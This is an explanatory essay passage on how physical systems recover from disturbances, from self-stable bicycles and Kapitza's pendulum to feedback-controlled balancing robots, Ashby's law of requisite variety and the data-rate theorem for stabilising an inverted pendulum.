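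A riderless bicycle can also recover from a sideways knock while it is rolling. When it leans, the front wheel turns toward the lean, which brings the wheels back under the weight. A bicycle can do this without the two effects usually used to explain it, the gyroscopic effect of the spinning front wheel and the caster effect of a wheel that trails behind the steering axis, as on a shopping trolley. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, built one with neither effect that still recovered when they knocked it sideways. Extra wheels spinning backward cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground ahead of the steering axis. According to Scientific American's *A Bicycle Built for None*, the researchers found no simple set of features that a bicycle must have to balance itself.

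The bicycle's energy comes from the person who sets it rolling. At 5 m per second, a 15 kg bicycle has about 190 J of kinetic energy. Drag and friction use this up, and the bicycle falls once it is too slow for its steering to keep it upright. A hard enough knock makes it fall sooner. If it recovers from a knock, it regains its balance but usually rolls off in a new direction.

Around 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that walked down a gentle slope with no motor or controller. Each step downhill adds energy, and each footfall loses some, with greater losses at higher speeds. A machine going slightly too fast therefore loses more energy than it gains and slows down, and one going slightly too slowly speeds up.

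A 10 kg walker taking 30 cm steps down a slope of one in forty descends 7.5 mm per step, which supplies about 0.7 J. It would take about 670 steps to descend 5 m. This would release the same 490 J that the rock turns into heat on its way down, but the walker's legs use the energy to keep up a regular gait. The walker stops on level ground, and too steep a slope, a large bump or a sideways knock can make it fall.

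So an object can recover from a disturbance without an onboard power source. But recovery still takes energy, and without an energy store or a motor, these objects recover only in conditions that suit their shape.

### Kapitza's pendulum

A supply of energy can keep a system in a position it would otherwise fall from, even without sensing. Kapitza's pendulum is a rigid pendulum whose pivot vibrates rapidly up and down. If the vibration is fast enough, the pendulum stands upright above the pivot and swings back toward upright after a nudge. It has no sensor, and the motor moves the pivot the same way whatever the pendulum does.

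Let the pivot's height be A cos ωt, where A is the amplitude and ω is the angular frequency, and let l be the length of the pendulum. For a small tilt φ away from upright,

φ″ = ((g − Aω² cos ωt) / l) φ.

The vibration term averages to zero over each cycle, so one might expect gravity to pull the pendulum down as usual. But the vibration also makes the tilt wobble. If φ̄ is the slowly changing part of the tilt, the wobble is about (A/l) φ̄ cos ωt. The tilt is therefore slightly larger when the pivot is at the top of its stroke, where the vibration term drives the pendulum toward upright, and slightly smaller at the bottom, where the same term drives it away. The effect toward upright is stronger because it acts on a larger tilt. Averaging over a cycle gives

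φ̄″ = (g/l − A²ω²/2l²) φ̄.

The upright position is stable when the bracket is negative, that is, when (Aω)² > 2gl. Krondorfer, Kainz and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition more systematically in *Kapitza's Pendulum as a Classical Prelude to Floquet-Magnus Theory*. They also simulated a 1 m pendulum with an amplitude of 5 mm and an angular frequency of 1,000 per second (about 159 Hz), and the averaged equation closely followed the slow part of the full motion. The equation is accurate only for small amplitudes and high frequencies. It also leaves out friction, which would bring the pendulum to rest upright, so the pendulum in the equation keeps swaying around that position.

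For a pendulum 20 cm long and a pivot amplitude of 1 cm, 2gl is 3.92 m²/s², so Aω must exceed 1.98 m/s. That requires an angular frequency of 198 radians per second, or about 32 Hz. At this frequency, the pivot's peak acceleration is about 40 times that of gravity.

The pendulum recovers only from a limited range of starting tilts. *Dynamics of a system of coupled inverted pendula with vertical forcing* (2018) finds that, for a single pendulum, this range is largest at particular amplitudes and frequencies. In the averaged approximation, a pendulum released from rest stays up if the cosine of its starting tilt is greater than 2gl/(Aω)². For the 20 cm pendulum, the limit is about 14 degrees at 32 Hz and 52 degrees at 40 Hz.

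Kapitza's pendulum, whose pivot is shaken rapidly by a motor, is an exception to the idea that open-loop action fails at the first unexpected push. It shows that a supply of energy can make an unstable equilibrium stable without any measurement. The result depends on how the energy is delivered, since the pendulum falls when the same motor runs at 20 Hz, even though it still supplies plenty of energy. A hurricane also has a large energy supply and uses no information.

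The vibration also can't adjust itself to suit a new target. In the ordinary version, the direction of the vibration determines which position becomes stable. *Extremum Seeking for Controlled Vibrational Stabilization of Second Order Mechanical Systems* (2025) adds a signal based on the squared gap between the pendulum's angle and a chosen angle. In simulation, the controller used this signal to guide the pendulum toward the chosen angle. Unlike the ordinary version, this method requires a measurement.

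### Why sensors, actuators and memory need free energy

Sensing also uses energy. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) describes a minimal physical agent, called a "causal agent". It has sensors that respond to its surroundings, actuators that change its surroundings, a memory that records what it senses and does, and a learning component that picks up the connections between the two. An outside source of low-entropy energy keeps the agent away from thermal equilibrium.

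*Entropy* measures how spread out or disordered energy is. The energy in a charged battery has low entropy, but once it spreads through a room as heat, it has high entropy and can do little work. Milburn and Shrapnel argue that a sensor can measure something accurately only if the sensor has lower entropy than the thing it measures. For example, if heat makes a tilt sensor's reading jitter by 10 degrees, the sensor can't reliably detect a lean of one degree. They also point out that an actuator in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings can't control them.

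In the model, each device has two states, separated by an energy E, and noise makes it jump between them at random. A sensor waits in the low-energy state until something outside lifts it to the high one. An actuator waits in the high-energy state and drops to the low one when it acts. If noise is a tenth as likely to knock a waiting device into the wrong state as to return it to the right one, the device spends one-eleventh of its time in the wrong state. A sensor would then give a false alarm about 9 per cent of the time.

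In the model, a sensor gains free energy E when something triggers it, and an actuator loses E when it acts, so the world does work on sensors and actuators do work on the world. Similarly, in the Watt governor, the engine lifts the spinning arms and the valve linkage then acts on the steam. An actuator needs a supply of energy to keep returning to its high-energy state, ready to act again, because in thermal equilibrium a low-energy state is always more likely than a high-energy one.

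One of Milburn and Shrapnel's examples is a source that fires particles at a small energy barrier. Slow particles bounce back and fast ones escape. At first the source fires both kinds equally often. Each returning particle counts as a reward, so the learning component gradually shifts the source toward firing slow particles. Someone who could see only the energy flows would notice that fewer particles were escaping and that the source's entropy had fallen. Energy from the source's power supply makes that fall possible, and the entropy of the surroundings rises.

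*A Physical Quantum Agent* (2020) makes a related point with a toy model of an agent that probes its surroundings with pulses of light. The better the agent has learned how the surroundings alter a pulse, the more likely its detector is to absorb the returning pulse. Pulses that the detector misses become heat, so learning may reduce waste even though it uses power. Both models are theoretical, and neither shows how much energy a practical machine would need.

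Reusing memory also takes a minimum amount of energy. Milburn and Shrapnel's agent has a finite memory, so it must eventually clear old records to make room for new ones. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that resetting one bit, whatever its previous value, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Before the reset, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterward it is always 0. That lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

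This limit is the usual answer to the puzzle of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a door. The demon seems to create a useful temperature difference without using free energy, but erasing its records of the molecules uses at least as much free energy as the sorting provides.

At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit, so the rock's 490 J would be enough for about 1.7 × 10²³ resets. For a balancing machine that overwrote 1,000 sixteen-bit tilt readings every second, the minimum power would be less than 10⁻¹⁶ W, and real electronics use far more than that. The limit has no practical importance for such a machine, but it does mean that no machine can keep sensing and recording forever without a supply of energy.

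A supply of energy doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn anything. In another of Milburn and Shrapnel's examples, the agent tries to learn how an outside device responds to its actions. If the device is too hot, random motion produces almost the same reading whatever the agent does. The surroundings must therefore have some order of their own. A balancing machine with a fixed control rule doesn't need to learn, but it still needs readings that vary reliably with its tilt.

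### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose an engineer replaces a balancing machine's battery with a cable to the mains. The machine still balances in the same way and responds to a shove exactly as before. On one reading of the 1943 definition, though, its behaviour is now passive, because an immediate input from outside powers its output.

Control theory avoids this problem by treating each connection separately. If only the shove counts as an input, the machine isn't passive, because it can return more energy than the shove supplied. If the power cable counts as well, the machine is passive, because it can't put out more than its stored energy plus all the energy it has received. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is more useful for comparing the machine with a marble. The marble returns using energy from the push that displaced it, while the machine can use energy from other sources.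 By this test, the rolling bicycle and the float valve in a toilet tank belong with the machine, because the bicycle is powered by its forward motion and the valve by water pressure.

A 10 kg soaring bird that sinks at 0.7 m per second in still air needs about 70 W to stay level, and rising air can supply all of it. The bird's muscles mainly hold and adjust its wings, so it uses a small amount of its own energy to control a much larger flow of energy from the air. The bird is passive in that most of the energy comes from outside, but it steers its own flight.

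In plants, sunlight can be both the energy supply and the signal that directs growth. But a seedling living on food stored in its seed will bend toward a light too faint to feed it, so the light directs its growth without powering it.

If a system's boundary is drawn wide enough, it includes every supply the system uses. The builders in *The ground of optimization* work in a sealed chamber that also holds their food, lighting and power source, so they can keep making repairs only until those supplies run out. Milburn and Shrapnel instead put the energy source outside the agent. They hold that physics constrains the choice of boundary, because some interactions are much stronger than others at a given scale of energy and time. The boundary needn't follow an object's surface, and random forces inside an agent's body may count as part of its environment.

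It makes little difference whether the balancing machine runs on a battery or a wall socket, as long as the motor can draw power when the machine tips. If the tilt sensor is disconnected, a machine on mains power still has more than enough energy, but the motor gets no signal about which way to turn the wheels.

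## How a balancing machine stays upright

A balancing machine stays upright by repeating its feedback cycle many times a second. Kumari, Chatterjee and Srivastava (2026), in *MagNav*, describe a small two-wheeled robot that completes the cycle every 5 milliseconds and runs on a battery that stores about 216,000 J.

### One cycle, from sensors to wheels

The robot has both a gyroscope and an accelerometer because neither is good enough alone. The gyroscope measures how fast the robot is tilting. Multiplying that rate by the time between readings gives the change in tilt, and adding up the changes gives the tilt. But a cheap gyroscope shows a small rate even when it isn't moving, and this error adds up too. In *Estimation of the angular position of a two-wheeled balancing robot*, Laddach, Łangowski and Zubowicz (2023) kept a robot with the same model of sensor still for about two hours, and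 its gyroscope read −1.9 degrees per second on average. Without correction, the estimated tilt would be wrong by almost 2 degrees after one second and by 115 degrees after a minute.

The accelerometer doesn't drift, because each reading measures the direction of gravity independently. But it also picks up every other acceleration, including motor vibration. If an upright machine speeds up at 2 m/s², its accelerometer shows a tilt of about 11.5 degrees. If the machine leans forward by that angle while speeding up at the same rate, its accelerometer shows no tilt.

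A *complementary filter* combines the two readings, relying on the gyroscope over short times and the accelerometer over long ones:

new tilt = w × (old tilt + tilting rate × time step) + (1 − w) × accelerometer tilt.

The weight w is close to 1, and is 0.98 in *The Wheelbot* (2022), which describes a robot that balances on a single wheel. Suppose the last estimate was 1.00 degrees, the gyroscope now reads 4 degrees per second and the accelerometer gives a tilt of 3 degrees. After 5 milliseconds, the gyroscope alone would give a tilt of 1.02 degrees, and the filter gives 0.98 × 1.02 + 0.02 × 3, or 1.06 degrees. One bad accelerometer reading has little effect, but over thousands of readings the accelerometer keeps the gyroscope's error from building up.

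Laddach and colleagues tested several filters on a moving robot. With readings every 2 milliseconds, the tilt calculated from the accelerometer alone had a root-mean-square error of about 12 degrees. Correcting for the robot's own acceleration, which they calculated from its wheel rotation, reduced the error to about 8.5 degrees. Adding the complementary filter reduced it to about 1.4 degrees, and to 0.9 degrees on a run they hadn't used for tuning.

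The controller in *MagNav* subtracts the reference value, zero degrees, from the estimated tilt and calculates a command for the stepper motors. These turn by a fixed angle with each electrical pulse, so faster pulses turn the wheels faster. The wheels roll in the direction the robot is leaning, which slows the fall, and the sensors take their next readings.

The robot also follows a magnetic strip on the floor, using a separate steering loop that runs 50 times a second. This loop speeds up one wheel and slows the other by the same amount. It runs on its own processor core so that its slower readings can't delay the balancing. On a 2.7 m test track with two right-angled corners, the standard deviation of the tilt stayed below 1.1 degrees.

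### Why the correction works

The simplest model of the machine is a mass at height l above an axle. For small tilts, its motion is

θ″ = (g/l)θ − u,

where θ is the tilt, g is the acceleration due to gravity and u is the correction from the wheels. The first term is the effect of gravity, which grows with the tilt. The correction u equals the forward acceleration of the wheels divided by l. Accelerating the wheels forward swings the mass backward relative to them, as anyone who has balanced a broom on one hand will have noticed.

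Without control, u is zero, and a machine that starts at rest with tilt θ₀ falls according to θ = θ₀ cosh(√(g/l) t). If l is 1 m, √(g/l) is 3.13 per second, so a tilt of 1 degree grows to about 11.5 degrees after one second.

Now let the controller set

u = Kpθ + Kdθ′,

where θ′ is the tilting speed and Kp and Kd are fixed numbers, or *gains*, that the engineer chooses. The equation of motion becomes

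θ″ = −(Kp − g/l)θ − Kdθ′.

A weight on a spring with a damper obeys the same equation. The weight returns to rest if the spring pulls it back and the damper removes energy, so the machine returns to upright if Kp is greater than g/l and Kd is greater than zero.

The *proportional* term, Kpθ, pulls the machine toward upright. If Kp is 5 and Kd is zero, the pull is too weak to overcome gravity, and a tilt of 1 degree still grows to 4.5 degrees in a second. If Kp is 25.8 and Kd is zero, the machine comes back but is still moving when it reaches upright, so it swings between 1 degree forward and 1 degree backward indefinitely. The *derivative* term, Kdθ′, opposes movement in either direction. *Electromechanical System Design for Self-Balancing Robot* (2023) describes this term as a damper that reduces oscillation. With Kp at 25.8 and Kd at 8, the tilt shrinks from 1 degree to 0.09 degrees in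 a second without swinging past upright.

With these gains, the tilt of 1.06 degrees and tilting speed of 4 degrees per second from the filter example give a correction of 25.8 × 1.06 + 8 × 4, or about 59 degrees per second squared. For a machine 1 m tall, the wheels must accelerate at about 1 m/s² to produce it. More than half of the correction comes from the derivative term, which responds to the fall before the tilt is large. Gravity cancels about 10 degrees per second squared of the correction, so by the next reading, 5 milliseconds later, the tilting speed has fallen from 4 to about 3.76 degrees per second.

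### The limit set by the motor

These equations place no limit on the motor's correction. If the motor can accelerate the wheels at no more than 2 m/s² and l is 1 m, a machine at rest starts to come back only when 9.8θ is less than 2, which means a tilt below 0.204 radians, or about 11.7 degrees. Beyond that, gravity outweighs the correction even at full power, whatever the gains.

A machine that is already falling must act at a smaller tilt. No controller can recover it unless θ + θ′/√(g/l) is below the same 11.7 degrees. Falling at 20 degrees per second adds 6.4 degrees to this sum, so the machine must act before its tilt reaches 5.3 degrees. A machine tilted by 15 degrees can still recover if it is already swinging back at 20 degrees per second. The states from which the machine can recover form the basin of attraction around upright, which a stronger motor makes larger.

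Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot*, found this sort of limit in a two-wheeled Lego robot. It recovered from pushes that moved it by more than 15 cm, but took over 25 seconds to settle after the last of them. It couldn't right itself after much larger pushes, which they attributed to the robot's instability and the limits of its motors. It also fell when they moved its target position too far at once, because the large error produced large motor forces.

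Too large a tilt can also reverse the effect of a correction. In *An experiment with a simple method for controlling an inverted pendulum*, Powers (1999) simulated a weight balanced on a moving cart, with a controller that set the weight's sideways position. Near upright, moving the cart left makes the weight accelerate to the right. Past roughly 30 degrees of tilt, the cart mostly drags the weight left with it. Negative feedback then became positive, and the simulated values grew toward infinity.

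### Removing one part at a time

If the battery goes flat while the machine is leaning by 1 degree, u is zero and the lean grows to 11.5 degrees within a second. The same thing happens with a full battery if the tilt sensor comes unplugged and the controller receives a steady reading of zero. It also happens if the motor burns out while the controller is still calculating the right command, or if every part works but the wire between the controller and motor has come loose. Someone who saw only the fall couldn't tell which fault caused it.

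A sensor can also fail by sticking at a wrong value. If it sticks at 1 degree, the wheels keep accelerating forward after the machine is upright, and it falls over backward.

Crossing the motor wires reverses the correction, which makes the machine fall faster than it would with no correction. The machine would still have all its parts, but its tilt would grow from 1 degree to 11.5 degrees in about a third of a second, if the motor were strong enough.

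Kumari and colleagues ran something like the sensor test on their robot's steering. They fitted infrared sensors at one end, for following a line of black tape, and magnetic sensors at the other. Using the infrared sensors, the robot lost the tape after 789 mm, at a corner under a spotlight of more than 10,000 lux, though its battery and motors were unaffected. Using the magnetic sensors, it followed a strip of the same shape through the same light and finished the 2,742 mm track.

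This machine needs all of these parts, and more of one doesn't make up for the lack of another. Kapitza's pendulum stays upright without a sensor because its motor shakes the pivot constantly, but a balancing machine's motor is idle when the measured tilt is zero.

### Changing the reference angle

An engineer can make the same machine hold a lean by changing the controller's reference angle from zero (upright) to r, which makes the proportional term Kp(θ − r).

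With only proportional and derivative terms, though, the machine settles at a lean greater than r, because gravity's torque grows as the machine leans. The correction balances gravity only when θ = Kp r/(Kp − g/l). With the gains used above, a reference of 3 degrees produces a lean of 4.8 degrees.

The machine also can't hold a lean while standing still. To stop a lean of 3 degrees from growing, the wheels must keep accelerating at about 0.5 m/s², which would bring the machine to 5 m/s after ten seconds. Designers use this to make balancing robots travel. In Powers's simulation, a controller for the weight's position sets the speed it should have, a controller for speed sets the acceleration, and a controller for acceleration sets how far the cart should be to one side of the weight. To send the weight to the right, the cart first moves left, which makes the weight lean to the right. This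 first move results from each controller setting the next one's target, and nobody programmed it as a separate step.

### A steady push

A steady wind pushes a marble in a bowl away from the bottom. If the force of the wind is a twentieth of the marble's weight, the marble rests where the side of the bowl has a slope of about one in twenty, which is 1 cm from the bottom in a bowl with a radius of 20 cm. Similarly, a force F stretches a spring of stiffness k by F/k. A stiffer spring stretches less, but it still stretches by some amount while the force lasts.

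Proportional feedback can't hold the machine exactly upright in a steady wind, because it produces a correction only when the machine tilts. A wind of 35 N on a 70 kg rider, centred 1 m above the axle, adds 0.5 rad/s² to the angular acceleration θ″. The machine then settles where (Kp − g/l)θ = 0.5, at a tilt of 1.8 degrees.

An *integral* term removes this offset. The controller adds up the error over time, multiplies the total by a third gain Ki, and includes the result in the correction:

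u = Kp(θ − r) + Kdθ′ + Ki∫(θ − r) dt.

The total keeps changing while any error remains, so the machine can settle only when the error is zero. By then the total has grown just enough to cancel the wind. The same term also corrects the lean from 4.8 degrees to the 3 degrees the engineer chose. Ki must be less than Kd(Kp − g/l), which is 128 with these gains, because a larger value makes the machine swing more and more widely.

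If the machine holds its tilt at zero while the wind blows, its wheels must accelerate downwind at 0.5 m/s² to stay under the rider. To stand still, it has to lean about 3 degrees into the wind. An outer loop that measures position can produce this lean by changing the reference angle.

A zero offset doesn't prove that an object uses feedback. Friction can hold a rock still against a light push, with no noticeable offset. But the rock doesn't come back after a push strong enough to move it.

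### Loop gain

*Loop gain* measures how strongly a feedback loop opposes a change. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, considers a system with one input, the variable it senses, and one output, which affects that variable in turn. Let U be the change in output for each unit of change in input, and V the change in input for each unit of change in output. The loop gain is UV. If the loop settles, a disturbance that would otherwise have moved the input by D moves it by

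D/(1 − UV).

Negative feedback makes the loop gain, UV, negative, so dividing a disturbance by 1 − UV shrinks it. When UV is −30, about 3 per cent of the disturbance remains. If a hill would slow a car by 31 miles per hour with the throttle fixed, a cruise control with that loop gain would limit the loss to 1 mile per hour.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that a car's cruise control measures only speed, yet it makes up for a hill, a headwind, a trailer or a tyre that is losing air. A balancing machine likewise responds to the tilt that a shove produces, so it doesn't need a sensor for the shove itself.

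A high loop gain also makes the exact strength of the parts less important. Lecture notes from Brown University give the example of an amplifier whose own gain doubles from 100 to 200. With full feedback, the gain of the whole circuit is G/(1 + G), where G is the loop gain written as a positive number, so it rises only from 0.990 to 0.995. But engineers can't raise the loop gain without limit, because a strong correction based on a late measurement can push the system past its reference.

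For the upright pendulum, the ratio of Kp to g/l plays a similar role. The ratio is 2.6 in the worked example, and the machine falls if it is 1 or less.

Passive objects can have a high loop gain too. If a weak spring holds a weight and someone adds a second spring 30 times as stiff, a steady push moves the weight only 1/31 as far as before. A loop gain of −30 gives the same reduction, so you can't tell a controller from a spring by the size of the reduction.

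### Powers's test for a controlled variable

Powers wanted a way to identify which variable an animal or person is controlling without relying on what its movements look like. In *The Nature of Robots* (1979), he argued that an organism's behaviour is a consequence of its motor outputs combined with outside disturbances, not the outputs themselves. The wheels of a balancing machine, for instance, move differently after every push, but its tilt keeps returning to the same value.

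In the simplest experiment in his 1978 paper, a practised subject used a handle to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots on a screen. The computer added a slowly varying random number to the bar's position, a disturbance the subject could detect only by watching the bar move. The bar stayed within about 2 per cent of full scale, and the handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. In experiments of this kind, the correlation between the handle and the disturbance was usually above 0.99, while the bar's correlation with either was usually below 0.1. Someone relying on correlation would therefore have ruled out the bar as the cause of the hand movements, even though it was the only thing the subject was responding to.

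In another experiment, the screen showed four bars, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four by equal amounts, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject chose one bar to hold steady, and Powers had to find out which. He calculated how much each bar would vary if the handle's movements were unrelated to its disturbance, and compared this with how much it actually varied. He combined the two figures into a stability factor, which is zero when they match and negative when the bar varies less than expected. It was typically between −4 and −9 for the chosen bar. For the others it was between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs.

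Powers's second step was to check that the subject had to sense the variable to control it. When he covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the bar began to wander. Covering the other bars made no difference. He describes typical runs and doesn't give the number of subjects, but the effects were large and he designed the experiments to be easy to repeat.

The paper doesn't mention springs or bowls, and the first step alone wouldn't exclude them. A marble in a bowl moves much less in gusty wind than one on a level table, because the sloping side pushes it back whenever it is displaced. If that push counted as the marble's output, the marble would also get a negative stability factor. It fails the second step because it has no sensor to cover. Bedau's most elaborate pendulum fails that step too, because none of its machinery measures where the bob is.

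A toilet tank passes the test. If someone holds the float up by hand, the valve and the water pressure still work, but the tank no longer refills after a flush. In a spring, the same coil both stretches and pulls back, so nobody can remove the measurement and leave the force. The test depends on finding a part that carries information about the variable and can be blocked separately from the part that produces the force. This is a workable answer to the equilibrium problem, but it isn't purely behavioural, because the tester has to know enough about the system to find its sensor.

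A controller can fail even when its sensor works. In a project at Harvey Mudd College, a robot tracked the angle of a pendulum mounted on it but could update its response only about twice a second, and the pendulum fell.

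## How much a regulator must sense

The Harvey Mudd robot's failure suggests that a regulator needs enough information, soon enough, about what is pushing it off course. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides a way to calculate the minimum it needs.

### Measuring information

*Information* is a reduction in uncertainty, measured in *bits*. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of eight slots. Finding it takes three yes-or-no questions, since each answer can halve the number of slots left, from eight to four to two to one. The uncertainty is therefore 3 bits. Learning that the marble is in one of the first four slots provides 1 bit of information and leaves 2 bits of uncertainty.

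The uncertainty among n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n bits. If some are more likely than others, the uncertainty is the *Shannon entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility.

*Mutual information*, written I(X;C), is how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about X, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) explains. If a balancing machine is equally likely to be leaning forward or backward, a sensor that always reports the right direction provides 1 bit. A sensor that is wrong one time in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 0.53 bits, and one that is wrong half the time provides none.

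### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist Ross Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the entry where they cross. The regulator's goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible, ideally just one.

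Ashby's law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the regulator never changes its response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. A given outcome can then occur at most once for each response the regulator has. With r disturbances and c responses, there must be at least r/c outcomes. Ashby called the number of different possibilities their *variety*. In bits, the law is

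V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Suppose a current carries a boat off its line by a whole number of metres from 0 to 7, with all eight distances equally likely. That is 3 bits of disturbance. A winch can either do nothing or pull the boat back by exactly 4 m, which is 1 bit of response. If the winch pulls only when the boat has drifted 4 m or more, the boat ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 m off its line. Those four outcomes, or 2 bits, are the fewest that any winch with two responses can achieve. Four responses could reduce the outcomes to two, and holding the boat to a single position takes eight responses.

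The winch also has to pull at the right times. If it pulled at random, the boat could end up anywhere from 4 m on one side of the line to 7 m on the other. Ashby covered this with a second version of the law in terms of entropy, where E is the outcome, D the disturbance and R the response:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

Only the part of the response that depends on the disturbance reduces the uncertainty. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together send him 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of what he would need to counter every manoeuvre.

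Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is a theorem about which tables are possible. No new device could overturn it. But it applies to a particular regulator only if that regulator's table meets the assumption.

### When the surroundings absorb the disturbance

The assumption is false for a marble in a bowl. Eight different pushes all end with the marble at the bottom, so the same outcome fills the whole column. Ashby allowed for such repeats by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the minimum by log₂ k bits. Here k is 8, so the bowl removes all 3 bits of disturbance and a regulator has nothing to do.

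A tortoise's shell also reduces many different blows and bites to almost the same slight effect on the tissues inside. Ashby contrasted the tortoise with an unarmoured fencer, who has to watch the opponent closely enough to parry each thrust. If both survive unhurt, their blood volume stays within normal limits, but only the fencer needed information about the attack.

Ashby summed up the law as "variety can destroy variety". *The Law of Requisite Variety* disputes the stronger claim that *only* variety can, since buffering reduces variety spontaneously. It gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. It succeeds partly because many paths lead to food. It also chooses repeatedly, and a hundred choices between two actions allow 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, so its variety over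 a minute is much larger than at one moment.

Under the law, a regulator with a loose target also needs fewer responses. If it doesn't matter whether the boat is 0 or 3 m off its line, the winch with two responses is enough.

A regulator that senses only the error can't respond until an error has occurred. A thermostatically controlled water bath can't detect that someone is about to put a cold flask in it, so it begins to respond only when the water cools. Ashby pointed out that the better such a regulator works, the less information it gets about the disturbance. If the temperature never changed, the regulator would get none. It therefore can't be perfect, but it can use small errors to prevent large ones.

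### What feedback can add to open-loop action

Ashby's correction for the bowl separates what the surroundings do from what the regulator does. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, made a similar separation between open-loop action and feedback. They measured control by how much it reduces the entropy of a system's state, and proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

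The left side is the reduction in uncertainty achieved with feedback. On the right, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction any open-loop action can achieve, and I(X;C) is the information the controller's measurement provides about the state X. Each bit of information from the measurement can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond the open-loop limit.

In their example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without measuring the state, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping swaps 0 and 1 and leaves them equally likely. A controller that measures the state gains one bit of information. It can then remove the one bit of uncertainty by flipping the system only when it is in state 1, so that the system always ends in state 0.

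The limit holds in general because the controller takes the same action whenever the sensor gives the same reading. Across those occasions it is acting in open loop and can't do better than the open-loop limit. The reading helps only because the controller starts with less uncertainty, by I(X;C) bits on average. The open-loop limit has to be the best result over all starting distributions because, as Touchette and Lloyd explain in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), an action may work better on the states left after a measurement than on the original mixture.

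If the controller had a third action, "set the state to 0", it would not need to measure anything. A funnel works similarly. If a ball is equally likely to enter at any of 16 positions and always leaves through the one hole at the bottom, the funnel removes 4 bits of uncertainty about the ball's position without a sensor. The bound allows this because all 4 bits belong to ΔH(open).

As a marble settles in a bowl, the entropy of its position falls, and the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much, just as when a memory bit is reset. Friction produces this rise. Without friction, the marble would roll back and forth indefinitely and its position would become no more certain.

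A controller can have plenty of information without getting near this upper bound. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random and a player replies with another. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, it is the computer's string. The best blind reply leaves 4.94 of the 5 bits of uncertainty about the output. Seeing the first digit lowers this only to 4.85, while a player who sees all five can match them every time and leave none. If that player instead replies with the opposite of each digit, they still have 5 bits of information but remove no uncertainty.

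A low-entropy state can also be the wrong one. In *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026), an agent has to go outside equipped for the weather, and can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home. If it stays at home every day, the result is completely predictable, but the task is never done. Because this blind policy removes all the uncertainty, Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't imply that an agent who is properly equipped on 99 per cent of days must know anything about the weather. The 2026 paper derives a different bound that does imply this, based on how far the results are from a stated goal. A balancing machine lying on its side is also in a predictable state, so a measure of control has to take the target into account.

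### How many bits keep a pendulum upright

An unstable system increases uncertainty about its state, unlike a funnel, which reduces it by itself. Touchette and Lloyd considered the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ), a formula that produces chaotic motion as each number determines the next. When r is 4, a small uncertainty about x doubles on average with each step, so it grows by 1 bit per step. If all of a controller's available actions leave the motion chaotic, the controller must gain information at least as fast as the uncertainty grows.

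The *data-rate theorem* applies the same reasoning to machines whose sensor and controller communicate through a limited channel. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions, and Nair and Evans with a version for systems with noise. In a linear system that changes in steps, each unstable component is multiplied at every step by a factor λ whose absolute value is greater than 1. To stabilise the system, the channel must carry more bits per step than the sum of log₂|λ| over all the unstable components.

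The upright pendulum changes continuously. If nothing controls it, the quantity θ + θ′/√(g/l), which combines its tilt θ and tilting speed θ′, grows by a factor of e^(√(g/l) t) in time t. The other combination, θ − θ′/√(g/l), shrinks on its own, so the regulator needs no bits of information about it.

Suppose the controller's information places the growing combination only within a range of 1 degree. For a pendulum 1 m long, √(g/l) is 3.13 per second, so after one second the range is about 23 degrees wide. The controller has no information about where in the range the pendulum is, so any push moves both ends by the same amount. Only a new measurement can narrow the range. A 4-bit message can pick out one of 16 equal parts, each 1.4 degrees wide, which is still wider than the original range. A 5-bit message can pick out one of 32, each 0.7 degrees wide, and if such messages arrive every second,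 the uncertainty shrinks toward zero.

The break-even rate is

√(g/l) / ln 2 bits per second.

The minimum rate for the 1 m pendulum is about 4.5 bits per second. The uncertainty doubles every 0.22 seconds, so the controller needs at least one yes-or-no answer in that time. For a 0.25 m pendulum, the rate is about 9 bits per second, because quartering the length doubles √(g/l). This is one reason a broom is easier to balance on a palm than a pencil. Controlling both through a single channel would take more than 13.5 bits per second.

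These rates are far below what ordinary sensors deliver. A sensor that sends a sixteen-bit reading every 5 milliseconds provides 3,200 bits per second, roughly 700 times the minimum for the 1 m pendulum. The controller could have worked out most of those bits from earlier readings and its own commands. To manage with 5 bits per second, the sensor and controller would need an efficient code and an accurate calculation of how the pendulum moves between messages.

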